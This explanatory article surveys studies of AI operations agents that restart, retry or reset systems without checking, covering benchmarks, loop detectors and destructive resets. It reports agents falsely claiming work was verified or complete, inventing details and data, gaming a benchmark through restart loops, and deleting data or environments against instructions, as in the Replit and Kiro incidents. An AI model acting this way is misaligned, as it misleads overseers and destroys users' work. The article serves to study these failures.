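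The value of a check depends on how much more often it passes when the repair has worked than when it has failed:

odds of success after a pass = odds before × P(pass if it worked) ÷ P(pass if it failed)

In the study by Luo and colleagues, correct solutions passed about 90% of the time and wrong ones about 38%, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by roughly 2.4. Listing the pods of the broken shop doesn't change the odds that the cart works, because the list looks the same either way. An agent that restarts the shop, lists the pods and closes the case hasn't learned whether the restart worked, so the restart still counts as cargo-cult if the other two conditions hold.

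Running more checks of the same kind won't help. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that judge whether a solution is correct. Some programs contained unjustified restrictions, such as a limit on which files a solution could change. The agents tested these programs only with solutions that respected the restrictions, so every test passed. The paper calls this "confirmatory self-testing".

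#### A restart under a deadline with no time to look

When every second of an outage costs money, an agent may be right to restart before investigating, as the microreboot experiments showed. Time pressure rarely justifies skipping the check afterwards, though, because a check such as a test purchase doesn't prolong the outage and is the quickest way to learn whether it is over. If the agent can't run a check, it can still report the restart as unverified.

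The evidence on how agents behave under pressure is mixed. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports 64 incidents with a coding agent and attributes 31 of them to the agent putting speed before verification. When told that something was broken in production, the agent skipped the build, bypassed failing checks and merged its changes before the tests had passed. Lin and colleagues added an urgent phrase to their tasks and found no clear change in how often agents acted without the missing record. Meiklejohn's log covers only one person's project, and an urgent phrase in an invented task may put less pressure on an agent than a real outage does.

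### Two objections

One objection to the term "cargo cult" is that it implies a program has beliefs. The islanders in Feynman's story expected aircraft, but it is far from clear that a language model expects anything. Shaw similarly objects to the word "hallucination" because she thinks it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks.

The definition avoids this difficulty because all three conditions concern behaviour. A reviewer can establish what the agent read, whether it acts differently on different readings and what it checked before closing the case. "Habit" here means only that the same action follows from different states. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons repeated useless movements between deliveries of food, and we can call that a habit in this sense without deciding what a pigeon believes. The phrase "cargo-cult behaviour" may still suggest beliefs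 to a reader who doesn't know the definition, so a report should state the conditions whenever the label matters.

The other objection, that human operators do the same, is true. Engineers' daily work inspired the runbook program in *SRE-Marathon*. A person who restarts a server without inspecting it, and doesn't check afterwards whether the restart worked, meets the definition as well as any agent.

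Human practice matters when someone is deciding whether to use an agent. The useful comparison gives people and agents the same incidents, tools and time, and counts how many faults each group wrongly closes. An agent could do better than human operators on this measure and still make cargo-cult restarts.

Comparing agents with human operators needs care because people leave poorer records. Shaw recalls a chemical plant where experienced operators noticed trouble from a new smell or a change in sound as they walked around. Such an operator might restart a pump for a good reason that isn't in any log, so a reviewer would have to ask the operator before calling the restart blind. An agent normally gets its information about the current incident through its tools or instructions, so a complete log is much less likely to omit evidence it used.

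## How often agents act without repairing, or report success they have not checked

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count actions that leave a fault in place and unchecked claims of success, both of which are close to cargo-cult restarts. The results vary widely with the conditions. Agents maintaining an application while dozens of faults overlap repair almost none of them, whereas agents given a single incident and half an hour repair the fault in well over half of cases. Nearly all of these figures combine restarts with rollbacks, changed settings and other remedies, so none of them is a failure rate for restarts alone.

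### Sixty faults in an hour

Tian and colleagues built SRE-Marathon to reproduce the simultaneous problems an on-call engineer may face. In each run, an agent looks after a working application, such as a shop made up of 20 services, while simulated customers use it. A program introduces about 60 faults at a rising rate over an hour, then none for the next half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven. The agent gets only a growing list of alerts, many of which could belong to more than one fault, and is not told when a fault begins.

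The benchmark's mix of causes follows the incidents in Microsoft's Teams service, so code bugs are the largest group. In one example, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price and therefore rejects everything under a dollar. This fault and most of the other examples in the catalogue would remain after a restart, so the results are a poor guide to hung processes, where restarts work best.

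The agent wakes every two minutes and has 110 seconds to work. It can read metrics, logs, traces and source code. It can also restart a service, add copies of it, roll it back, change a setting or patch the code. Tian and colleagues score the whole run with one formula:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Here *a* is 1 if the agent linked an alert to the fault, *b* is 1 if it named the right service and the exact setting or piece of code, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault. Because the terms are multiplied, a later stage counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, but no agent did. An agent that found every cause but repaired nothing would score 66.7.

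A repair counts only if it lasts until the researchers' program removes the fault, four to twelve minutes after the fault began, and the agent acted on an affected service. If a fault never produced a visible symptom, the researchers check whether the agent corrected the faulty setting or code.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. One was the fixed runbook program that looks up each alert in a table. The other nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, both chosen partly for their low price. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by written rules and calls the model once per turn, scored highest with 41.3 out of 100. About 26 of those points came from linking alerts to faults, 15 from naming causes and only 0.2 from repairs. The runbook came second with 33.5.

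The runbook, which chooses a remedy from the alerts alone, repaired the most faults while they were active, at 2.4%. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another. These figures come from a single schedule of faults for each application. On a different schedule, an agent called ReAct repaired only 5.1%.

These figures are low because agents either didn't act or took actions that didn't work. ORBIT, an agent that Tian's team wrote for the benchmark, never changed anything and still scored about 26 for linking alerts. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, took 46 actions across the three applications with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them reached faults that it never repaired. The same was true of 28 of the 30 actions by OpenSRE, an open-source SRE agent. The runbook took the most actions, 179, but only four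 reached a fault that it went on to repair. Almost half of Keep-agent's 69 actions were on services with no active fault.

As the faults piled up, ReAct went from writing about four reports per turn to more than 35, while the number of times it read the system's state rose only from about nine to 14. An agent can mark an incident as resolved in these reports, but none of the published measures compares that claim with what happened to the fault. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents fail to repair faults, but not how often they wrongly report success.

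Some of the failed actions may have been the right remedy applied too late, which a count of actions can't distinguish from a useless restart. Tian and colleagues describe two runs with the same fault, a deployment that specified a nonexistent version of the program and needed to be rolled back. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the symptom disappeared and did not return. In the other run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also identified the affected service, but it first tried two settings changes that had no effect and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back two minutes before the fault expired, and the repair didn't take effect in time.

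The researchers also counted how many customer requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, compared with a run in which nobody acted. This measure looks too unstable to show whether the runbook's useless restarts and rollbacks hurt customers. The runbook's total was 11% higher than with no action, but the total for OpsMem, a diagnosis method that took only five actions in three runs, was 24% higher, and ORBIT's was 7% lower even though it did nothing.

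### Why agents do better on single incidents

The SREGym results are very different. Clark and colleagues found that agents resolved between 57.3% and 78.5% of the failures, depending on the agent, the model and whether the system also had harmless disturbances. Their test of a repair is also strict, because it checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy again.

Both studies used Kimi K2.5, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap. With that model, Stratus ended 57% to 61% of the failures in SREGym, while no agent in SRE-Marathon's main runs repaired more than 2.3% of the faults. The agents were different programs, but a gap this large suggests that the conditions matter more than the differences between the agents.

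Time is one of those conditions. In SREGym, the agent has up to 30 minutes to work on one problem, and the fault doesn't expire. The average time to end a failure ranged from about six to 22 minutes, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. Many of SRE-Marathon's faults would have expired by then. With Kimi K2.5, the SRE-Marathon agents that linked many alerts to faults typically took two and a half to three minutes to do so, leaving only 60 to 90 seconds of a four-minute fault for diagnosis and repair.

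The number of simultaneous faults probably matters as well. Tian and colleagues ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules, in which every fault stayed active until the end of the run:

| Faults per run | Repaired | Linked, located and repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

With five faults, ReAct came fairly close to what Stratus achieved in SREGym with the same model. The table can't separate the effects of overlapping faults and extra time, because the short runs changed both, along with the machines and the fault schedules. But more time alone didn't solve the problem. In the ten-fault runs, the most common outcome was an action that failed to repair the fault, which happened for 56% of faults.

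Results on a real service would probably fall between those of the two benchmarks. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose a heavier load than a typical hour in production, so 2.4% is too pessimistic a forecast for ordinary incidents. SREGym may be too optimistic, because its largest application has about 40 services and big companies run thousands. SREGym's results also depend on the type of failure. Codex repaired 67% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, but only 41% of 13 problems of new types, such as failing disks and metastable overload.

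### Repairs without a correct diagnosis

Agents often repair a fault that they have diagnosed wrongly. In SREGym, agents that gave a wrong diagnosis still ended the failure 35% to 59% of the time. Combining the published success rates shows that 18% to 47% of all successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. In SRE-Marathon's short, five-fault runs, ReAct repaired 15 of the 30 faults but had named the right cause of only six.

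Part of this comes from strict grading. SREGym's grader rejects a diagnosis that meets fewer than seven of its nine criteria, and SRE-Marathon gives no credit for a correct cause if it is described in unexpected words. Some remedies, such as a rollback, also work without a full diagnosis.

Clark and colleagues saw two patterns in these repairs. In the first, the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. This resembles the habit behind cargo-cult restarts, although it could also be a sensible first attempt. In the second, the agent noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried something else, which is the opposite of that habit.

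Their evidence for the second pattern is thinner than it first appears, because only one of four comparisons shows noticeably more repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis. Stratus running on Sonnet 4.6 without disturbances averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, which fits an agent that keeps checking and trying. With disturbances, it averaged 1.6 in both cases. When Stratus ran on Kimi K2.5, the averages hardly differed, with or without disturbances.

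Conversely, agents still did not end the failure in 12% to 31% of cases after a correct diagnosis, so an unrepaired fault is weak evidence that the agent didn't investigate. The agents in SREGym ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands before they first changed anything. If they restarted services by habit, they usually did so after inspecting the system at length.

### How many of the actions were restarts

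Tian and colleagues don't divide the agents' actions by type, so their results don't show how many of ReAct's 46 actions were restarts. The runbook's rules give a rough idea of how common restarts are, but only for that method. Its table covers 18 kinds of alert and prescribes a restart for seven, a rollback for six and extra copies of the service for five. Any alert not in the table also leads to a restart.

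Some of these rules can't fix some faults. For example, a deployment may specify a version of the program that doesn't exist. Kubernetes can't start the container, which stays in a waiting state and triggers an alert. If no higher-priority alert fires, the runbook restarts the pod. The new pod uses the same missing version and gets stuck too, but the runbook marks the incident as resolved because the restart command succeeded. It is unknown how many of the 179 actions followed this course.

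In SREGym, between 29% and 40% of the commands that Claude Code and Codex used to change the system were "kubectl rollout" commands, which Clark and colleagues describe as restarting a deployment. These agents changed the system only a few times per problem, so Claude Code used roughly one such command per problem and Codex slightly more. The same command can also roll back a deployment, and some restarts are a necessary last step after correcting a setting. Restarts are probably routine for these agents, but the figures don't measure how many were useless.

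In some problems, the agent's mistake was failing to restart. One of SREGym's metastable failures begins with a setting that makes programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent has to correct the setting and then restart the programs to clear the backlog. In one run, the agent blamed a network delay that didn't exist, tried to remove it and never restarted anything. A simple rule against restarts would not have changed that run, and it would have prevented a better agent from finishing the repair.

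The most direct evidence about blind restarts comes from a flaw in an older benchmark, ITBench. It was released in 2025 and tests agents on IT work, including SRE. Clark and colleagues cite a finding from the original Stratus paper that a program could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting pods in a loop. After a restart, the software that created the fault lost track of the pod, so the alert cleared and the benchmark counted the problem as repaired, although nothing had addressed the fault. A good score on those eight problems doesn't show whether an agent found the cause or restarted everything.

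### Shallow fixes and needless repairs

Reading individual runs helps explain how an agent goes wrong, which success rates don't show. *Between Promise and Pain* (Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues, 2025), a study from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, did this with about 40 failure cases in AIOpsLab, one of the first benchmarks to let agents investigate faults in a live system. It compared single agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with teams of three, in which one agent reasons, another carries out commands and a third criticises. The models were GPT-4o and o1, which are far weaker than current ones, so the study's descriptions are more useful than its rates.

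In one run, somebody had set the number of copies of a user service to zero, so the service wasn't running. The agent found connection errors in another service's log, traced them to the missing copies and started one copy, which got the service working again. But it didn't investigate why the number had been zero, left the wrong value in the stored deployment settings and reported that there was no problem. The service would stop running again the next time someone deployed it from those settings.

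This agent chose a remedy that fitted what it had observed, so the run isn't cargo-cult behaviour. But the repair, like a restart of the leaking cart service, would have passed an immediate test without removing the fault.

Other runs had no fault. A database took longer to start than the service that used it, so the service recorded connection errors until the database was ready. The last line of the log showed that everything then started normally. Many agents still spent a long time testing connections, and Cornacchia and colleagues found that they processed about five times as much text per step as in runs with real faults. One agent tried to modify the cluster's DNS service, which translates names into network addresses, and another tried to create an index in the database, though neither was related to the errors. The agents had instructions only to check for problems and name suspects,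 not to repair anything.

Needless repairs are hard to catch afterwards, because a service that was already working will still pass tests run after the repair. Only a measurement taken before the repair would show that the errors had already stopped.

The agents also often called tools that didn't exist or gave tools the wrong inputs. These invalid calls made up 4.6% of all calls in successful runs and 23.2% in failed ones. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that misusing tools harms diagnosis. But trouble with diagnosis could also cause the invalid calls, since an agent that is lost may start guessing at commands.

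Better information helped a lot with some problems. When the researchers replaced raw measurements with tools that summarised them, the single agent running on o1 named the right service first in 85% of runs with performance faults, up from 30%. The model was the same, so at least some of the failures came from how the agent received the data rather than from a fixed habit.

### Checks that pass a wrong answer

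In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined a larger set of 310 ITBench runs by an SRE agent built with Codex, which allows a comparison between failed and successful runs. They labelled each run using a list of 14 failure patterns, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or verifying a result incorrectly. The list came from an earlier analysis of more than 1,600 runs by other agents.

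| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure patterns per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Recall is the share of true causes that appeared in the agent's answer, so the study measures diagnosis, not repair. Its scores will soon be out of date. Sebin and colleagues cite a 14% success rate on ITBench as an example of a number that explains nothing. By May 2026, Stratus running on Sonnet 4.6 could repair 83% of the 34 problems that SREGym had taken from ITBench and AIOpsLab.

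Across all three models, incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. The agents tended to "declare victory" without checking their answer against the state of the system. With Gemini-3-Flash, this pattern was 52% more frequent in failed runs than in successful ones. The agent often found the right signals but stopped before checking its conclusion against them.

The same article first calls incorrect verification a "fatal" flaw but later lists it among the recoverable flaws, which also appear in successful runs. The link with failure is also partly a matter of definition, because a run that ends with a confident wrong answer will tend to count as both a failure and a case of incorrect verification. The study therefore supports the conclusion that bad checks are associated with wrong answers, but it doesn't show how many of the failures a better check would have prevented.

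The other two models had more basic problems. In 92% of its failed runs, Kimi-K2 showed a mismatch between reasoning and action, often working out the right next step and then running a redundant or irrelevant command. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same mismatch in 94% of its runs and lost track of earlier parts of the conversation in 24%. If such an agent restarted a service after reading evidence against doing so, the log would look like a cargo-cult restart. But the agent might have forgotten the evidence or failed to carry out its own plan, and an instruction to check first would not fix either problem.

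Sebin and colleagues recommend that software outside the model require evidence, such as a cleared alert or a healthy measurement, before an agent may finish. This would stop an agent from finishing without checking anything. But in some ITBench problems, a restart loop could clear the alerts without repairing the fault, so the kind of evidence required matters too.

### Unchecked claims in everyday work

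Benchmarks use invented incidents, and agents may behave differently when they work for real people. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 by its staff. It published the results in June 2026 in the model's system card, a report on how the model was tested. Much of the work was programming and running software. Anthropic had Claude search the records for clear problems or mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped the findings.

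Claude stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 cases (4.6% of the sample). In another 16 cases (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In three cases, Claude invented important details it had never observed. In one of these, which concerned a security test, it reported a problem as if it had tested for it, but the test session was empty.

In the case closest to a restart, an employee had just launched a change and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched for one type of error, found none in the first six minutes and reported that the release looked healthy. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off, although 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names. Claude then estimated that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true figure was around a million.

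Claude's check was accurate, but Claude wrongly treated the absence of one error as proof that there were no others. An agent could make the same mistake after restarting the cart service if it looks only for the time-outs that triggered the original alert. It would miss customers who now get a different error because the new process can't find the price service.

In another case, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude was supposed to run the report, but it only did several checks that examine a program without running it, then told the employee that the work was "verified end-to-end". The employee ran the report straight away and got an error. This case is closer to an unchecked restart than the monitoring case is, because Claude could easily have run the report first.

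A similar claim appeared in a session that Anthropic selected because the value of its work was close to the median. Claude had translated a set of test questions and described its code as "verified by tonight's run". The run had taken place, but Claude had changed the code since, and the employee had to press it to run the final version. Similarly, a health reading taken before a restart is not evidence that the restart worked.

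The 4.6% and 1.8% shares are hard to interpret as rates. The sample includes sessions in which Claude had no reason to claim that anything worked, so the share among sessions with such a claim must be higher. The search probably also missed some false claims. In the release and the revenue report, the error was discovered because production failed or the employee ran the program. If nobody had tested the result, the record might have contained nothing suspicious. The reviewer was itself a Claude model and may have wrongly flagged some sessions. Anthropic also gives no separate figure for restarts or for repairs in general.

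Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that in automated tests the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Staff still saw it state easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerate how complete its work was and repeatedly try actions that weren't working. Anthropic didn't publish new counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the 16 cases in 886 would have fallen.

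## Repeating an action that has already failed

When a command fails, an agent can repeat it, change it or stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) match each choice to a kind of error. If a server is temporarily unavailable, the same request may work in a moment. If an edit fails because the agent left a required field empty, the agent has to fill it in. If a server refuses access because the agent lacks permission, repeating the request won't help, so the agent should stop and tell the user.

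Agents sometimes fail to retry after a temporary error, and sometimes keep sending requests to a service that has refused them access. In one of Woo and colleagues' tests, repeating a call was the right response to a temporary error, but five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases. In another test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the smaller of two models, the agent sent the service 7.7 requests on average, and in a third of the runs it wrote a results file with invented data. Each model had only six tasks, so these shares are rough.

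Most research on repetition counts repeated searches, file reads and code edits. It helps explain why an agent might restart a service repeatedly, but it doesn't show how often agents do so.

### When a retry is safe

A retry is sound if the fault is transient, the operation can safely run twice and the waits between attempts grow. The waits might be one, two, four and then eight seconds, a pattern called exponential backoff. The longer waits give the program being called time to recover and limit the overload that retries can cause. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that the coding agent OpenCode has backoff built in.

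Agents can easily overlook whether an operation is safe to run twice, which matters because an error message doesn't prove that the operation failed. Suppose the online shop charges a customer's card $40. The payment service takes the money, but its confirmation is lost on the network, so the agent sees only a time-out. If the agent sends the request again, the customer pays $80, no matter how long the agent waited before retrying.

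One protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent retries a request. The payment service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without charging the card again. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and details, and a rounded time. If the agent recomputed the key after the rounded time had changed, the service would treat the retry as a new purchase. Rounding the time too coarsely would make two genuine orders for the same item look like one.

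The other protection is to look for the charge before resending the request. A recent charge may not be visible yet, so the check needs three possible answers: done, not done and unknown. If the answer is unknown, the agent should wait and look again.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested both protections together in a simulated office, where one task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after the system had received it. An agent that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for the protected agent. The researchers had instructed the first agent to retry blindly, so the 72% is a measure of the harm blind retries can do, not of how common they are. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried completed 80% of tasks, compared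 with 72% for one that checked and then retried if necessary.

A second restart can interrupt the first, so restarts aren't always safe to repeat, even though restarting a service twice usually leaves it in the same state as restarting it once. If the cart service needs 90 seconds to load its data and the agent tests it after 60, the test will fail. If the agent responds to every failed test by restarting the service and testing again after 60 seconds, it will keep the service down indefinitely.

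### How a failed attempt can encourage another

A language model writes by estimating what is likely to follow the text it can currently read, which is called its context. An agent's context normally includes its earlier commands and their results, so a failed command becomes part of the text the model continues.

Researchers measured the effect of repetition in ordinary text before agents were common. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues gave a 750-million-parameter model sentences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 random strings of words. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with more repetitions until it levelled off, and it rose fastest for sentences with a high initial probability. In an example from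 *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 3% to almost 100%.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar bias when models choose between actions. They asked models to pick one of ten buttons, each with a different average reward. They tested for frequency bias, the tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the context, by writing histories of random presses that ended with up to 100 repeats of one button. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its average reward was low.

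The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy. Over 50 free choices, it tried only about 65% of the buttons and settled on the best it had found. In incident work, frequency bias would lead an agent to restart a service because its log is full of restarts. A greedy agent would keep restarting the service because a restart had worked before, and would never find out whether something else worked better.

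*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested how recording a failed tool call in a model's context affects the chance that the model repeats it. The experiment used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and measured how likely they were to write a faulty call before and after the call and its error message appeared in the context. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 6% to 54%. It rose almost as much when a neutral "Call recorded" replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the text of the call itself. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the much larger models that now run most agents.

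*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models what such contamination could cost. Suppose a task has T steps, each with an error rate of ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher rate of ε₁ after a failed attempt:

P(first attempt succeeds) = (1 − ε₀)^T

P(retry succeeds) = (1 − ε₁)^T

With ten steps, an increase in the error rate from 2% to 5% would reduce the chance of success from 82% to 60%.

### Why deleting the failure doesn't help

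Deleting a failed attempt from the context and starting afresh does not always stop a model from repeating it. When Gumaan tried this with a model of 500 million parameters, the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. Deleting the attempt restored the context that had produced the mistake, and because the model was set to always choose the most likely text, it made the same mistake again.

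Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found much the same in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They stopped it at 300 points mid-task and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

The two experiments used different calls, which may explain why a record encouraged repetition in one and discouraged it in the other. Gumaan planted mistakes that the models were unlikely to make on their own, and having them in the record made them more likely. Chen and Singh's team removed calls that the model had just chosen, so without the record it was likely to choose them again. The larger model may also be better at using the record.

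Agents can forget what they have already tried during long incidents, because the software around them often summarises a long history to save space. Chen, Singh and colleagues define a loop as repeating an earlier call and getting the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when given its full history and in 57.3% when given summaries. If a summary of an outage leaves out the first restart, the agent may well order another restart for the same reasons.

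Runs with loops also failed more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. That doesn't prove that loops cause failure, since a hard task could lead to both. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Its loops were apparently more a symptom of difficulty with the tasks than the cause of its failures. The same training raised the success rates of two larger Qwen3 models by about seven percentage points, so loops probably did cause some of their failures.

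### Trial and error without useful feedback

An agent can also be stuck while trying something new each time. In *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications*, Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add checkpointing to 16 scientific programs. A checkpoint saves a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash. An automatic validator stopped each modified program partway through, relaunched it and compared its output with the correct output. The agent had up to ten attempts.

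Agents running on three models succeeded in 41 of the 48 combinations of program and model. Six of the seven failures involved three programs whose essential data was scattered across many modules. For these programs, the validator usually reported only a symptom, such as wrong output, and not which data was missing. The agent guessed at a cause, changed the code and got another result that barely narrowed the search. Some failed attempts took more than 300 minutes.

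An agent that restarts the cart service and then checks only the error rate is in a similar position. If the errors continue, a simple hang is unlikely, but the missing setting is just one of many possible causes left. The agent could then try rolling back and adding memory without learning much from either.

Some agents never stop. *Executable Ground Truth* (Dhatri C and Yashwanth) presents TraceRoot, a 2026 benchmark in which agents read the logs of a broken service and repair its source code. Three models that reason before they answer repaired all five test incidents, while three that don't scored one out of five, mainly because they didn't finish. These unfinished runs can't be counted as loops, because an agent can continue indefinitely without repeating itself, and five incidents are too few for a reliable rate. An agent that never finishes wastes time and money, but unlike one that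 makes a cargo-cult restart, it hasn't declared a broken service repaired.

### How loop detectors work

Many agents run inside software that checks for repetition. A common method computes a short code, called a hash, from each call's tool name and inputs. Identical calls produce identical hashes, so they are easy to count. Barbaste and colleagues describe very different rules in the coding agents they examined. The threshold for OpenHands comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues.

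| Agent | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Three identical calls in a row | Asks the user whether to continue |
| Hermes | Two identical failures | Warns the model; an automatic stop after eight is off by default |
| OpenHands | Same action and result four times in a row, among other patterns | Marks the agent as stuck |
| Gemini CLI | Five identical calls | Stops the loop |
| Pi | None | Continues until the model stops calling tools |

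*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a second method, which counts the steps since the agent's state last changed and raises an alarm when there are too many.

Both methods could easily miss repeated restarts. An agent can restart the cart service with a restart command, by deleting its pod, or by scaling it down to zero copies and back up to one. These commands have the same effect but different hashes. Kubernetes also gives each replacement pod a new name, so even the delete command changes each time. In the detector that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes, any change of inputs ends the streak. A detector that counts steps without change may also miss the restarts, because each one produces a new pod with a new start time. To catch them, it would have to check whether customers' requests still fail.

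Looser detectors could catch some of these cases. *CANDID* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The detector reduces each action to a coarse description, looks for repeats and cycles, and has a language model confirm any loop it finds. A similar detector for online services could treat every command that restarts the cart service as the same action. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) gives a language model a digest of a coding agent's last 24 actions and asks whether the agent is stuck or making progress. Signs of progress include a change in the failure and a new hypothesis. The model might recognise a repeated restart even when it is worded differently, but it can also be wrong.

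Detectors can also raise false alarms. An agent waiting for a slow service to start may check its status five times with identical inputs, which is sensible if the answer might change. Of the repeated calls that Qwen3-8B still made after being trained to avoid loops, 69.8% returned something new.

Even correctly detecting repetition may not help much. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and its success rate hardly changed. A detector that triggers only on the third or fifth restart also can't catch an agent that restarts a service once and wrongly closes the case.

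### What a second attempt needs

Repeating a failed action is worthwhile if something relevant has changed since the first attempt. If the fault is transient, waiting may be enough. Otherwise, the system must have changed or the agent must have learned something new about the cause.

Variety alone doesn't give an agent the information it needs to succeed. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes attempts to rescue failing coding agents by giving them a fresh context, in effect restarting them. The agents then failed in a different way but didn't succeed more often. The experimenters also gave an agent all the different failed code changes for a task, labelled as failures, and found no evidence that this helped. The failed changes were varied, but none showed what a correct one would look like.

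After a failed restart of the cart service, the agent could check the settings for the cause. If it finds that the price service's address is missing and restores it, a second restart makes sense even though the command is the same.

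## Resets that destroy state

A useless restart usually wastes a few minutes and causes some requests to fail, but a reset can erase everything the system had stored, even when it works. It removes a fault by deleting the state that contains it, and that state may be the data the system was meant to keep.

Suppose the cart service crashes whenever it loads one damaged record from its database. A restart fails because the new process loads the same record. Emptying the database stops the crashes, but it also deletes every customer's saved cart. An agent that then adds an item to a cart and reads it back will find nothing wrong. This test would expose most failed restarts, but the agent would notice the missing carts only if it had counted the records before and after the reset. The reset also destroys the damaged record, which was the best clue to the bug that wrote it.

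Guessing is therefore a much worse policy with resets than with restarts, especially quick restarts such as microreboots. Suppose it takes two minutes to check that a database has a recent backup, and that rebuilding lost orders by hand would take 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes. If an hour of outage costs about as much as an hour of that work, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unrecoverable loss exceeds 1 in 30,000, and an agent that hasn't looked at the database can rarely be sure the chance is lower than that.

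### From clearing a cache to rebuilding an environment

How much harm a reset does depends mainly on whether another copy of the state exists.

| Reset | What it removes | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a cache | Temporary copies of recently used data | The original data, after a slow period |
| Discarding uncommitted code | Edits not yet saved in the project's history | Often nothing |
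| Deleting a storage volume | A database and anything else stored there | A backup kept elsewhere, without the newest data |
| Deleting and recreating an environment | Programs, settings, permissions and possibly data | Stored templates for the programs and settings, backups for the data |

The same command can belong on different rows. Clearing the cart service's cache is harmless if the database holds every cart, but it deletes recent carts if the service writes them to the cache first and copies them to the database every few minutes. A coding agent that returns a project to its last saved version does no harm if the only edits since then are its own failed attempts, but if a programmer spent the morning working in the same folder, it deletes that work too.

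An agent can also destroy state without intending a reset. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and each move then destroyed a file. The agent listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. The old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed, so this check couldn't show that the move had worked. The user has since deleted the original post, so this account relies on Vanlightly's second-hand summary.

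Vanlightly also describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to change nothing. It then told the owner, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises their account, in which Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" and a 13-hour interruption followed.

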